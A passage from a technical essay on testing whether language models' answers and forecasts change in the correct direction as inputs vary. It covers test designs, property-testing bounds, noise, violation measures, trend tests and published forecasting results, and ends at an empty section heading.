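The number is this low because all ten sweeps from a base case share one prompt, the base case itself. Real records often have values that are not on the grid, such as an age of 43 when the nearest test values are 40 and 50. Each sweep then needs five new prompts, for a total of 10,000. Sharing also means that if the answer to the base case happens to come out too high, it can cause violations in all ten sweeps, which will look like ten separate failures. Repeating the base prompt a few extra times reduces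 this risk and adds little work.

A tester can also use more base cases and fewer values per parameter. With three values instead of five, 390 base cases take 8,190 prompts. This works better if violations depend mostly on the kind of case, but it is more likely to miss a dip partway through a sweep.

Even so, 200 base cases yield only 2,000 of the grid's 10 × 5⁹ = 19,531,250 sweeps. Dominance pairs test parts of the grid that these sweeps miss. In a dominance pair, one case is worse than the other on several parameters and better on none, so the model should not rate it as less serious. Suppose a triage model rates a healthy patient 30, and 50 or more when any one reading worsens. When all four readings are bad, it rates the patient 20, perhaps because so many alarming numbers at once look like faulty equipment. Every single-variable sweep from the healthy patient passes, but the dominance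 pair of the healthy patient and the patient with four bad readings fails because the sicker patient gets the lower rating.

If all 19.5 million sweeps were in order, no dominance pair could fail, because the tester could get from one case to the other by worsening one parameter at a time, and the rating would never fall on the way. In the example, at least one step between "healthy" and "all four bad" must therefore lower the rating, but the 2,000 sweeps didn't include it. Dominance pairs also help detect drops that are too small to notice individually. If five changes each wrongly lower a rating by one point, chance variation may hide each drop, but the combined drop of five points is easier to see.

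Dominance pairs can also miss errors. If four parameters together raise the rating by 40 points and a fifth wrongly lowers it by 5, the rating still rises and the pair passes. So dominance pairs should be used along with the sweeps, and they should vary in how many parameters they change.

| Design | Prompts, before repeats | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cross all values | 9,765,625 | Only what happens between the chosen values |
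| Single sweeps from 200 base cases | 8,200 | Failures in combinations far from the base cases |
| Five dominance partners for each of those base cases | 1,000 more | A wrong move that the other changes outweigh |

A dominance pair also needs a sound expected direction. The tester can check this by looking for a series of one-parameter changes that leads from the better case to the worse one, with a clear expected direction at every step. In the triage example, going from 16 breaths a minute at 98% saturation to 28 breaths at 90% passes this check, because the breathing rate can rise while saturation is still normal, and then saturation can fall. Going from 16 breaths at 90% to 28 breaths at 88% fails, because the breathing rate has to change while saturation is low, and the expected direction of that step is unclear.

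### How few queries can be enough

Computer scientists in the field of property testing have studied a closely related problem for decades. They want to know how many values of an unknown function an algorithm must look up to tell whether the function is monotone. To be certain, it may have to look up nearly all of them, since a single wrong value can be anywhere. The algorithm is therefore only required to distinguish, with high probability, a monotone function from one that is ε-far from monotone, and it may give either verdict on functions in between. *An optimal lower bound for monotonicity testing over hypergrids* (Chakrabarty and Seshadhri, 2013) gives the standard definition. A function's distance from monotone is the smallest fraction of its values that must change to make it monotone, and the function is ε-far if this distance is at least ε.

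The obvious methods do badly. One is to compare random neighbours. In the list 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, half the values must change to sort the list, but only one pair of neighbours, 10 and 1, is out of order. In a list of a million numbers with the same pattern, the algorithm would almost never pick that pair. Another method is to compare the values at random positions. Lecture notes from MIT give the list 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on, where again half the values must change. Each number is out of order with only one other, so the algorithm needs about √n random positions before it is likely to pick both numbers in a pair.

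Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999), in *Spot-Checkers*, found a much faster method based on binary search, which works like looking up a word in a dictionary by opening it in the middle, deciding which half the word is in and repeating with that half. The algorithm picks a random position, reads the value there and searches for that value as if the list were sorted. If the search ends at a different position, the list is not sorted.

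Suppose the list is 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 7 and we pick the third position, which holds 4. The search for 4 starts at the middle position, which holds 3. Since 4 is larger, the search moves right and never reaches the third position, so the list fails the test. The searches for 2 and 6 also fail, while those for 1, 3, 5 and 7 succeed.

The values that the search can find are always in increasing order, as 1, 3, 5 and 7 are. For any two of them, there is a point where their searches part ways, and there the value on the left must be smaller than the value on the right. So if a list is ε-far from sorted, at least a fraction ε of its positions must fail the search. Otherwise, changing the few that fail would be enough to sort the list. Each random pick then has a chance of at least ε of exposing the problem, and a small multiple of 1/ε picks will very probably do so. A search takes about log₂ n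 steps, which gives a total of roughly (log n)/ε queries. (Ergün and colleagues assume that all values are different. Where a model gives ties, the algorithm can treat the later of two equal answers as the larger.)

Testing d parameters with n values each takes about d times as many queries as testing one. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri gave a method that needs about (d log n)/ε queries in *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (2012). In a 2013 paper, they proved that no method can do substantially better, even one that chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. Raskhodnikova's 2025 lecture *Sublinear Algorithms* still lists this as the best possible result for functions that can take many values.

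For ten parameters with five values each and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10 × 2.32 / 0.1 = 232 tests. It leaves out a constant factor, so 232 is not a reliable count of the tests needed, but the number is still far smaller than the 9.8 million combinations in the full grid. The method behind the formula extends the "edge tester", which picks settings at random and changes one parameter. This is encouraging for sweeps of a single parameter, provided the base cases come from the whole grid and are not, for example, 200 variations on one healthy patient.

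The definition of distance limits what we can conclude from these numbers. On this grid, a model is 0.1-far from monotone only if nearly a million answers would have to change. A model that goes wrong only for elderly patients with a rare combination of readings may be much closer than that, and then the test isn't guaranteed to find its errors.

The test needs fewer queries when there are fewer possible answers. If the answer is yes or no, testing one parameter takes about 1/ε queries, however many values the parameter has. *Parameterized Property Testing of Functions* extends this to r possible answers, with about (log r)/ε queries. A forecaster that answers only in multiples of 5% has 21 possible answers, so on a ladder with 1,000 thresholds, the factor multiplying 1/ε falls from log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 to log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4. *Adaptive Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity on the Line* (2018) shows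 that the number of queries cannot be much lower than (log r)/ε.

For yes-or-no answers with many parameters, Black, Chakrabarty and Seshadhri (2022), in *Directed Isoperimetric Theorems for Boolean Functions on the Hypergrid*, reduced the number of queries to about n√d/ε². Raskhodnikova's lecture lists a later result by the same three researchers that removes the factor n. For parameters with two values, *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* (2025) shows that the square root is close to the best possible (its n is the number of parameters). With ten parameters, the square root lowers that factor only from 10 to about 3.2, and dividing by ε² instead of ε can cancel the gain.

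The bounds are useful for ladders with hundreds of thresholds and for deciding whether a test with many parameters is feasible. They don't matter for a single sweep of five or ten values, because the tester can ask about every value.

### When the answers are noisy

Counting the values that must change works badly with noisy answers. Suppose the answers in a rising sweep are 0.51, 0.50, 0.53, 0.52, 0.55 and 0.54. Three of the six must change, so the distance is one half, the same as for the badly jumbled lists above. Yet the answers clearly rise overall, and none is off by more than 0.01.

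*Lp-Testing* (Berman, Raskhodnikova and Yaroslavtsev, 2014) measures distance by the size of the changes instead. For a function f with values between 0 and 1, the L₁ distance is the smallest possible average of |f(x) − g(x)| over all monotone functions g. For the six answers it is 0.005, which seems about right. This distance also takes fewer queries to test, because the test can ignore small errors, however many there are. A function of one parameter takes about 1/ε queries, regardless of how many values the parameter can take, and a function of d parameters takes about (d/ε) log(d/ε).

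Real answers are seldom perfectly monotone, so a tester may prefer a tolerant algorithm, which accepts small departures and rejects only large ones. For one parameter and the L₁ distance, Berman and colleagues need about ε₂/(ε₂ − ε₁)² queries to accept anything within ε₁ of monotone and reject anything beyond ε₂. That is about 31 queries for limits of 0.01 and 0.05, but 500 for limits of 0.04 and 0.05, because the algorithm must then tell apart models that are almost equally close to monotone. *Testing k-Monotonicity* (2016) gives tolerant algorithms for d parameters, but the number of queries they need grows exponentially with d or with √d.

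These theorems also assume that a function always returns the same output for the same input, but language models often give different answers to the same prompt. Many of the standard algorithms reject at the first violation, so they would fail a model whose average answers are in perfect order but whose individual answers vary. Using the mean or median of repeated answers reduces the problem, but five repeats would turn the 8,200 prompts into 41,000.

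### Searching for failures

Random base cases are the right choice for estimating how often a model fails, but they are a poor way to find rare failures. If one base case in 10,000 leads to a violation, a random sample of 200 has about a 2% chance of including one.

Directed search uses the answers so far to decide what to ask next. Fluri and colleagues compared it with random sampling by testing the chess engine Leela Chess Zero on 50,000 positions with each method. When a position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating the board doesn't change the game, so the engine's evaluation, which runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, should stay the same. Their directed search was a genetic algorithm that started from 1,000 random positions and kept those whose evaluations changed most when the board was rotated. It then swapped pieces between those positions, made small random changes and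 repeated the process for up to 20 generations.

The evaluations differed by more than 0.75 in 0.01% of the random positions. The genetic algorithm found such differences in 0.09% of its positions, and in 0.2% and 0.08% in two more runs. But the evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in only about 9% of its positions, compared with 15% of the random ones.

The search does better on large failures because positions with serious errors tend to be near positions with moderate ones, a pattern that random sampling doesn't use. Knowing how the model works can also guide the search. Fluri and colleagues tested a small language model that predicts whether a legal case involves a breach of human rights. Rewording the fact to which the model gave the most weight reversed half of its "no breach" predictions, while rewording a randomly chosen fact changed few predictions.

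The same approach should work for numerical sweeps, though the chess and legal experiments tested whether answers stayed the same, not whether they moved in the right direction. The tester can score each base case by the largest move in the wrong direction in any of its sweeps, keep the highest-scoring cases, change one or two of their other parameters and run the sweeps again. Base cases where the answers rise least are also worth pursuing, since a small further change may make the answers fall instead.

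With a language model, such a search will also pick up flukes. Among thousands of noisy answers, the largest wrong-way moves are often the ones to which chance contributed most. The tester should therefore collect new answers for every violation found and discard the old ones. Even then, the failure rate can be estimated only from the random base cases, because the search selects for violations.

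## Measuring violations and separating them from noise

Once the answers are in, the tester has to decide how bad each violation is and whether it could be chance. Here are two series of answers that should both rise with the parameter:

- Series A: 0.20, 0.35, 0.30, 0.45, 0.50
- Series B: 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.10

Each series has four steps between answers, and one of the four goes down. But the drop in series A is small and the next answer is higher than the one before the drop, while series B ends lower than it started.

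### Counts, ranks and sizes

In both series, 25% of adjacent steps go the wrong way. The distance used in property testing, which is the smallest share of answers that would have to change to put a series in order, is also the same for both, at one answer out of five.

Comparing every pair of answers works better than comparing only neighbours. Five answers form ten pairs. Series A has only one pair in the wrong order, while series B has four, because its last answer is lower than all four before it.

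Fluri and colleagues used a measure based on ranks. Let d be the difference between an answer's position in the sweep and its rank by size. The Spearman correlation of n answers without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

and the violation is (1 − ρ)/2, which is 0 for perfect order and 1 for perfectly reversed order. In series A, the second and third answers have swapped ranks, so Σd² = 2, ρ = 0.9 and the violation is 0.05. In series B, the last answer is four places out and the others one place each, so Σd² = 20, ρ = 0 and the violation is 0.50. Fluri and colleagues called a violation strong if it exceeded 0.2.

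Ranks don't reflect the size of a drop, however. The series 0.20, 0.90, 0.21, 0.95, 0.97 also scores 0.05, although it contains a drop of 0.69. Ties can make the violation score too high. If a model predicts totals of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 11, the totals never fall, but with the usual treatment of ties ρ is only 0.71 and the violation is 0.15, three times that of series A. With five answers, a series that has ties but never falls always scores below 0.2, so it raises the average violation without adding to the number of strong violations.

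Yuan and colleagues measured size directly. For answers y₁, …, yₙ that should rise, their measure is the mean backward step:

(1 / (n − 1)) × Σ max(0, yᵢ − yᵢ₊₁).

The average drop per step is 0.05/4 = 0.0125 for series A and 0.40/4 = 0.10 for series B. Dividing by the number of steps keeps long sweeps from counting for more than short ones, but it also dilutes isolated failures. A single drop of 0.40 scores 0.10 in a sweep of five values and only 0.02 in a sweep of 21. The largest drop from any earlier answer to any later one is therefore also worth reporting. It is 0.05 for series A and 0.40 for series B.

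### The nearest monotone series

Another measure of size is the distance between the answers and the closest series that never falls. A procedure called isotonic regression finds that series. It goes through the answers from left to right, and when an answer is lower than the one before, it replaces both with their average. If that average is lower than the answer before it, the procedure adds that answer to the average too, and it continues until nothing falls.

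In series A, 0.35 and 0.30 both become 0.325, giving 0.20, 0.325, 0.325, 0.45, 0.50. In series B, 0.50 and 0.10 average 0.30, which is lower than the preceding 0.40, so 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10 all become their average, 0.333, giving 0.20, 0.30, 0.333, 0.333, 0.333. These are the non-decreasing series with the smallest sum of squared differences from the original answers. The distance, which is the square root of the average squared difference, is 0.016 for series A and 0.132 for series B.

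The L₁ distance of Berman and colleagues averages the absolute changes and pools answers using medians instead of averages. It gives 0.01 and 0.08. Pooling should give more weight to answers averaged over more repeats.

Pooling is risky as a way to repair answers, as the election example showed, but it is harmless as a way to measure violations, as long as readers don't mistake the distance to the nearest monotonic series for the distance to the truth. In series B, for example, pooling changes the last three answers, although probably only the last one is wrong.

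### The monotonicity score M

Libert and colleagues wanted a score that allows for chance. Their models chose between two actions at J = 5 levels of a rising quantity, such as the price of an upgrade. Let p̄ⱼ be the share of answers at level j that chose a given action, based on n = 500 answers (100 for each of five wordings). The total movement T adds up every step regardless of direction, and the net movement N compares only the two ends:

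T = Σ |p̄ⱼ₊₁ − p̄ⱼ|,  N = |p̄_J − p̄₁|.

If the series never reverses direction, T equals N. N/T is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 for series A and 0.10/0.70 = 0.14 for series B.

Random variation creates some back-and-forth even in a model whose true rate is the same at every level. With σⱼ² = p̄ⱼ(1 − p̄ⱼ)/n, the expected amount is

E = √(2/π) × [Σ √(σⱼ² + σⱼ₊₁²) − √(σ₁² + σ_J²)].

Each square root in the brackets is the standard deviation of a difference between two levels. The factor √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 converts a standard deviation into an average absolute difference. The score is then

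M = N / (T − E) if T − N > max(E, (J − 1)/n), and M = 1 otherwise.

The term (J − 1)/n matters when nearly all answers agree. The estimated noise is then close to zero, so without this term one or two stray answers could lower the score.

If each rate in series A comes from 500 answers, then E = 0.072. This is less than the back-and-forth, T − N = 0.10, so the correction applies and M = 0.30/(0.40 − 0.072) = 0.92. For series B, E = 0.074 and M = 0.16. If each rate in series A came from only 100 answers, E would be 0.16, which is more than the back-and-forth, and M would be 1. Because the same series can score higher with less data, M means little without the number of answers behind it. The correction also subtracts too much when a curve really rises, making M too high, because noise causes less back-and-forth there than on the flat curve that the formula assumes.

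N and T both use absolute values, so M gives a steady fall the same score as a steady rise. The series 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 has N = T = 0.40 and scores 1, even if the answers should rise. Five identical answers also score 1, because T − N = 0. A tester who knows the expected direction can remove the absolute value from N and use N/T, which runs from −1 to 1. This ratio is +0.75 for series A, −0.14 for series B and −1 for the falling series.

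| Measure | Series A | Series B | Backward series | Flat at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent steps violated | 25% | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| All pairs violated | 10% | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| Spearman violation | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 | Undefined |
| Mean backward step | 0.0125 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Largest drop | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Distance to nearest rising series | 0.016 | 0.132 | 0.141 | 0 |
| Net over total movement | 0.75 | 0.14 | 1 | Undefined |
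| M, with 500 answers per value | 0.92 | 0.16 | 1 | 1 |

Series B and the backward series have the same mean backward step, although series B fails in only one place and the backward series fails everywhere. No single row usefully distinguishes all four series.

### How often chance reverses a step

Suppose a model's average answers to two neighbouring prompts are 0.50 and 0.52, and single answers vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the tester runs each prompt once, the second answer is 0.02 higher than the first on average. The variances of independent answers add, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.0707. The second answer is lower than the first when the difference is below zero, which is 0.02/0.0707 = 0.28 standard deviations below its average. If the answers are normally distributed, this happens 39% of the time.

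Averaging 25 answers per prompt divides the standard deviation by √25 = 5, from 0.05 to 0.01. The standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.0141, zero is now 1.41 standard deviations below the average, and the step reverses only 8% of the time. In general, for a true step δ, a standard deviation σ and n answers per prompt,

P(reversal) = Φ(−δ√n / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. To bring the chance of reversal below 5% in this example, the tester needs 34 answers per prompt, and below 1% takes 68.

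Real answers are not exactly normally distributed, partly because models round them. The formula helps with planning, but the tester still has to measure the variation.

To estimate σ, the tester can ask some or all of the prompts again. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, studied how models change a probability after reading one more sentence, which annotators had marked as strengthening or weakening a statement. For 20 pairs of such sentences, Jhang asked the model every question a second time in an independent call. With two answers to each prompt, the tester can estimate σ by dividing the standard deviation of their differences by √2.

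With σ = 0.05, the difference between two single answers has a standard deviation of about 0.07. The drop of 0.40 in series B is 5.7 standard deviations, far too large for chance even if each number is a single answer. The dip of 0.05 in series A is only 0.7 standard deviations, and a dip at least that large would occur 24% of the time if the two true averages were equal. If each number in series A is the average of 25 answers, the dip is 3.5 standard deviations, which is too large to believably attribute to chance.

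The same idea gives a noise floor for a whole sweep, which is the violation expected from a monotonic model with the same amount of noise. The tester takes the rising series closest to the measured one as the true averages, adds random noise of the measured size, and calculates the mean backward step. Repeating this many times shows what chance alone produces. For series A, the noise floor is about 0.010 with single answers and 0.0014 with averages of 25. The observed value of 0.0125 is only slightly above the floor for single answers but about nine times the floor for averages of 25.

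Averaging can also show how much of a violation is systematic. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of their forecaster, the monotonicity violation fell by 53%. If the violation had all been normally distributed noise around tied probabilities, it should have fallen by 1 − 1/√10 = 68%, and by even more where the true probabilities were in the right order. Some of the violation was probably systematic, though occasional outliers could also explain the smaller drop, because averaging reduces their effect more slowly.

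Violations caused by noise can still matter. If a hospital asks a triage model about each patient only once, noise can put two patients in the wrong order. Fluri and colleagues argue that a model whose randomness alone often makes it inconsistent should not be trusted with high-stakes decisions. It makes sense to report violations both for single answers, which users will see, and for averages, which show what the model tends to answer.

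Repeating one prompt also doesn't show how the result would change with another wording, so a result from one template applies only to that template until the tester has tried others. For example, Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured models' internal activity and found that changing only the wording made a trend across model sizes positive in 21 cases and negative in 15.

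### Why the spacing changes the count

Suppose a model's average answer rises steadily by 0.40 over the range of a parameter, without a single dip, and single answers again have a standard deviation of 0.05. The number of violations then depends on how finely the tester divides the range:

| Steps in the sweep | True size of each step | Chance that a step reverses | Reversals expected |
|---|---|---|---|
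| 4 | 0.10 | 8% | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 39% | 7.8 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 44% | 17.8 |

As the steps between the numbers in the prompt get smaller, the share of comparisons that violate monotonicity approaches 50%, the same as for a model that answers at random. This happens even though the model hasn't changed and its average answers are all in the right order.

Coarse grids, by contrast, can hide violations. If the tester had asked only for the first, third and fifth values of series A, the answers would have been 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, with no violation. More repeats on a fine grid would solve both problems, but they require many more model calls. As a compromise that needs fewer calls, the tester can keep the fine grid and compare answers several steps apart, where the true difference is larger but the noise is not.

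This makes the share of violations hard to interpret on its own. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports reversal rates of 28% to 33% for five models on English questions that test whether probabilities change in order as a dose changes. These rates may reflect a real problem, but a model whose average answers are in order could also produce them if the true steps are small and single answers are noisy.

Percentages from small tests are also imprecise. In the same work, Gemini Flash 3's reversal rate ranges from 32% in Chinese and Russian to 47% in Japanese, with 72 pairs of answers per language. If the pairs were independent, each rate would have a standard error of nearly 6 points, and the 15-point gap would be less than twice the standard error of the difference between two rates. Chance could easily produce a gap that large between the highest and lowest of ten languages.

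### Tolerances

Many testers deal with noise by ignoring drops below some limit. A fixed limit is easy to explain, but probabilities near 0 and 1 need more care than those in the middle. If a model gives 52% to an event and 48% to a broader event that includes it, the error is minor. If it gives 5% and 1%, the gap is still 4 points, but the model has rated the narrower event five times as likely as the broader one.

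Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, scale the gap to allow for this. Let a be the probability of the narrower event and b that of the broader one. If a ≤ b, the violation is zero. Otherwise it is

v = (a − b) / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001).

The formula is based on a forecaster that simulates the world many times and counts how often the event happens. The count varies most when the event's probability is near one half. Paleka and colleagues set the limit at v = 0.129, which corresponds to 400 simulations and a gap of 2.58 standard deviations. The pair 5% and 1% scores 0.166 and fails, while 52% and 48% scores 0.057 and passes. The dip in series A also passes, with a score of 0.076, but the drop in series B scores 0.68 and fails.

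Their other measure is the largest profit that a Dutch book against the forecaster can guarantee, when the forecaster's odds move with each bet according to a logarithmic rule. For a pair in the wrong order, it works out as

−2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))).

Paleka and colleagues set the limit at 0.01, the profit from a forecaster that assigns probabilities of 50% and 60% to two opposite outcomes. The election example, with 50% for the larger margin and 40% for the smaller, also yields 0.01. The dip in series A yields 0.003, and the drop in series B yields 0.22.

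These limits are reasonable conventions, but they don't measure any particular model's noise, as Paleka and colleagues make clear for the first one. For two equal probabilities of 50%, the first limit allows gaps up to 0.091. If the model's single answers have a standard deviation of 0.05, about 10% of such ties will fail by chance, instead of the intended 0.5%. A tester who has repeated the prompts can replace the assumed standard deviation with the measured one.

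A limit on single steps also misses a gradual decline. With a tolerance of 0.05, the answers 0.50, 0.46, 0.42, 0.38, 0.34 pass at every step, although they fall by 0.16 in total when they should rise. The test catches such a series if it also applies the tolerance to the largest drop from any answer to any later one.

### Trend tests

A trend test checks whether the answers rise overall by more than chance would explain. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test suits repeated answers at several values of a parameter. It compares every answer with every answer at a higher value and counts the comparisons in which the answer at the higher value is larger, with ties counting one half. With five answers at each of five values, there are 250 comparisons. If the parameter has no effect, the expected count is 125 with a standard deviation of about 21, so a count of 160 or more is evidence of a rise, significant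 at the 5% level.

Suppose the repeats vary so little that all 25 comparisons between any two values agree. Series A then gets a count of 225, which is overwhelming evidence of a rise, and series B gets 150, which is not significant. But the dip in series A is now certain too, and the series still passes the test. The trend test can't replace the measures above, because a significant trend rules out a flat response but not violations.

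The test also assumes that the answers at different values come from unrelated cases. If the same base cases appear at every value, Page's test is a better choice because it first ranks the answers within each base case. The Cochran–Armitage test is a similar test for yes-or-no answers.

In *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?*, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of 8,756 neighbourhoods in four American metropolitan areas and asked whether each characteristic, such as income, raised some aspect of residents' travel, lowered it or did neither. A regression on real phone-location data supplied the expected direction. They then ran two one-sided Jonckheere–Terpstra trend tests for each characteristic, one for movement in the expected direction and one for the opposite. They labelled a characteristic as aligned if only the first test was significant, as opposite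 if only the second was, and otherwise as having no clear trend.

The third label keeps a weak result from counting as a pass or a failure. The expected direction also needs caution because Abrar and colleagues define it as the sign of the regression coefficient, however small the coefficient is. If a true coefficient is 0.01 and its standard error is 0.05, the estimate has the wrong sign 42% of the time. A model whose answers move in the true direction will then look "opposite" almost as often as "aligned".

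The sign of a slope near zero is too unstable to test, whether the slope comes from the data or from the model's answers. The tester should leave out parameters whose expected effect is indistinguishable from zero. If the expected effect is clear but the model's answers barely change, the tester should record insensitivity rather than a violation.

### Testing many variables

The single sweeps described earlier, with 200 base cases and ten parameters at five values each, contain 8,000 adjacent steps. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per step, a model that ties at every step would produce about 40 false violations, so here too the worst cases need to be rechecked with fresh answers.

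Tests for whole parameters raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If a tester checks ten parameters at the 5% level and none has a real fault, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. Two corrections are common. Holm's method compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest k such that the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the k smallest as findings. It is designed to keep false alarms to 5% of the accepted findings, on average.

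If the ten p-values start with 0.001, 0.004, 0.008, 0.019 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.1, Holm's method accepts two findings, because the third p-value, 0.008, is more than 0.05/8 = 0.00625. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four, because the fourth, 0.019, is below 0.05 × 4/10 = 0.02. Abrar and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg to screen many characteristics at once, while Jhang used Holm to test four hypotheses per model setup. It seems sensible to follow this division, using the looser method to list parameters to investigate and the stricter one for a public claim that a model mishandles a particular parameter.

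Neither method corrects p-values calculated as if related answers were independent. Two neighbouring steps share an answer, and all ten sweeps from a base case share the base prompt. A tester who estimates uncertainty by resampling should therefore draw whole base cases with all their sweeps. Jhang similarly resampled whole images, keeping all of each image's questions together, 5,000 times.

### Deciding before the results are in

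A tester who sees the answers before choosing a direction, a measure and a threshold can nearly always find a combination that makes a model look bad, or one that makes it look good. Choosing the direction after seeing the slope doubles the false-alarm rate of a one-sided test from 5% to 10%. Choosing among the eight measures in the table above after seeing the answers can raise it further.

Before the formal runs, Jhang fixed the hypotheses and their directions, the treatment of missing answers, the correction for multiple tests and the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI), which was 5 percentage points for movements in probability. Jhang also decided in advance that an effect with a clear direction but an estimate under 5 points would be reported as "direction confirmed; point estimate below the SESOI". One hypothesis was that models' answers move less when a sentence begins "Someone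 said that" than when the prompt presents it as something learned. In a locally run Qwen3-8B, the difference was statistically significant but only 1.97 points.

Some changes to a test's procedure partway through are harmless. Jhang rewrote the rules for extracting numbers from replies after seeing how the format failed in trial runs, but without looking at the probabilities. For a monotonicity test, the tester should likewise use a small trial set to settle the directions, ranges, spacing, number of repeats, tolerance and main measure, and then run the full test on different base cases.

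### A minimum report

A reader can judge a sweep from five results. The table gives them for the two series, assuming each number is the average of 25 answers and individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Result | Measure | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share violated | Adjacent steps that go down | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Size | Mean backward step | 0.0125 | 0.10 |
| | Largest drop | 0.05 | 0.40 |
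| Direction | Net over total movement, with its sign | +0.75 | −0.14 |
| Noise floor | Mean backward step expected by chance | 0.0014 | 0.0028 |
| Sensitivity | Highest answer minus lowest | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The list includes sensitivity because a model that always answers 0.30 has no violations. Sensitivity also has to be compared with chance, because with this much noise, the highest and lowest of five averages would differ by about 0.02 even if the number had no effect on the model's answers.

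For a test with many sweeps, the tester should report these results separately for each parameter and keep hard constraints apart from soft expectations. Alongside any averages, the tester should give the number of base cases, the spacing, the number of repeats and the share of replies discarded. It also helps to print a few of the worst sweeps in full, after confirming them with new answers, because an average backward step of 0.01 can come from small backward steps in every sweep or from a drop of 0.40 in one sweep out of ten.

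## Forecasts across dates and thresholds

Deadlines and thresholds impose some of the clearest hard constraints on forecasts, and researchers have tested language models against them since 2023. In some tests the forecasts were in nearly perfect order, while in others most series of questions contained violations. Models improved over those years, but much of the difference in results comes from whether a model answers the questions in a series separately or together.

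### Records and counts across years

Fluri and colleagues wrote 50 questions about quantities that should only move in one direction over time: sports records, the number of people who have accomplished some feat, and the total number of times something has happened. They asked the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 each question about five different years between 2025 and 2040, using a separate query for each year. They prompted the models to consider several views and then give a single best estimate, not a range.

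With the randomness setting at zero, GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations (a rank-based score above 0.2) on 21 of the 50 questions, or 42%. GPT-4 had them on 8, or 16%. Five different numbers in random order would score above 0.2 in 82.5% of cases, so GPT-3.5-turbo had about half as many strong violations as random answers would. These rates are rough because there were only 50 questions. The 95% confidence intervals are 29% to 56% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 8% to 29% for GPT-4.

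Because the score uses only ranks, tiny reversals can count as strong violations. Suppose a model predicts sprint records of 9.56, 9.57, 9.55, 9.58 and 9.54 seconds for the five years. The violation is 0.35, well over the limit, although the answers all fall within 0.04 seconds of each other. A forecaster who expects the record to hardly change could produce this series by chance. The same disorder would be harder to excuse in forecasts of a count of climbers, which should grow noticeably between dates.

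Chance may matter more in the monotonicity test than the paper's control suggests. The control repeated identical questions from the paraphrase test, where chance explained less than a fifth of the strong violations. But a strong violation there required a gap of more than 0.2 between two probabilities, whereas a difference of a hundredth of a second can reverse the order of two predicted records. Fluri and colleagues also ran the monotonicity test with the randomness setting at 0.5, taking the median of six answers instead of three. Strong violations fell from 21 to 13 for GPT-3.5-turbo and from 8 to 6 for GPT-4. The researchers saw no significant effect of the setting. Since the setting and the number of answers changed together, the cause of the drop is unclear, but using more answers may have smoothed out some accidental reversals.

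For a few questions, Fluri and colleagues plotted all six of GPT-4's answers for each year. In some plots, a line can stay within the spread of answers without ever moving the wrong way. They consider this too lenient a standard. Suppose a model expects the 100-metre record to be between 9.50 and 9.55 seconds in 2025 and between 9.45 and 9.58 in 2030. One can pick a falling pair of values from these ranges, but the ranges still contradict each other, because a record of 9.55 or better in 2025 cannot become 9.58 by 2030. This argument is good for ranges that a model gives as its forecast, but weaker for the spread of six answers, which shows how much the model's best guess varies from run to run, not how uncertain the record is.

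### Answering everything at once

Two years later, the reported results looked far better. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark built from questions on Kalshi, a market where people trade contracts on future events. It covers 1,367 events with a total of 72,136 possible outcomes. Some outcomes form ladders, such as bitcoin ending 2026 above $200,000 and above $220,000. For each ladder, Yang and colleagues calculated the share of adjacent steps in the right order, counting ties as correct. They then averaged these shares within each event and across events.

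Of the 21 models scored this way, 16 had more than 97% of steps in order. The lowest score was 90.1%, for Grok-3-Mini, and the highest was 99.9%, for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. More reasoning seems to help, since GPT-5 scored 96.2% at the minimal setting and 99.0% at the medium one.

This test was much easier, however. The prompt listed all the outcomes of an event and asked for a probability for each in a single reply, so the model gave its answers together. The prompt also included each outcome's latest market price. Market prices for nested outcomes are usually in order, since traders can profit from a reversal, so a model that stayed close to them would pass without understanding how the outcomes were related. The prompt did tell the models not to rely on market data alone.

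The score is also lenient. A ladder of 11 outcomes with one reversal still scores 90%, and if one ladder in ten has such a reversal and the rest have none, the average is 99%. A fair number of ladders can therefore be faulty even when the average is in the high nineties. Even so, recent models keep most of their probabilities in order within one reply. This is useful to people who ask for all the probabilities at once, but many forecasting systems receive their questions one at a time.

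### The same ladders, asked separately and together

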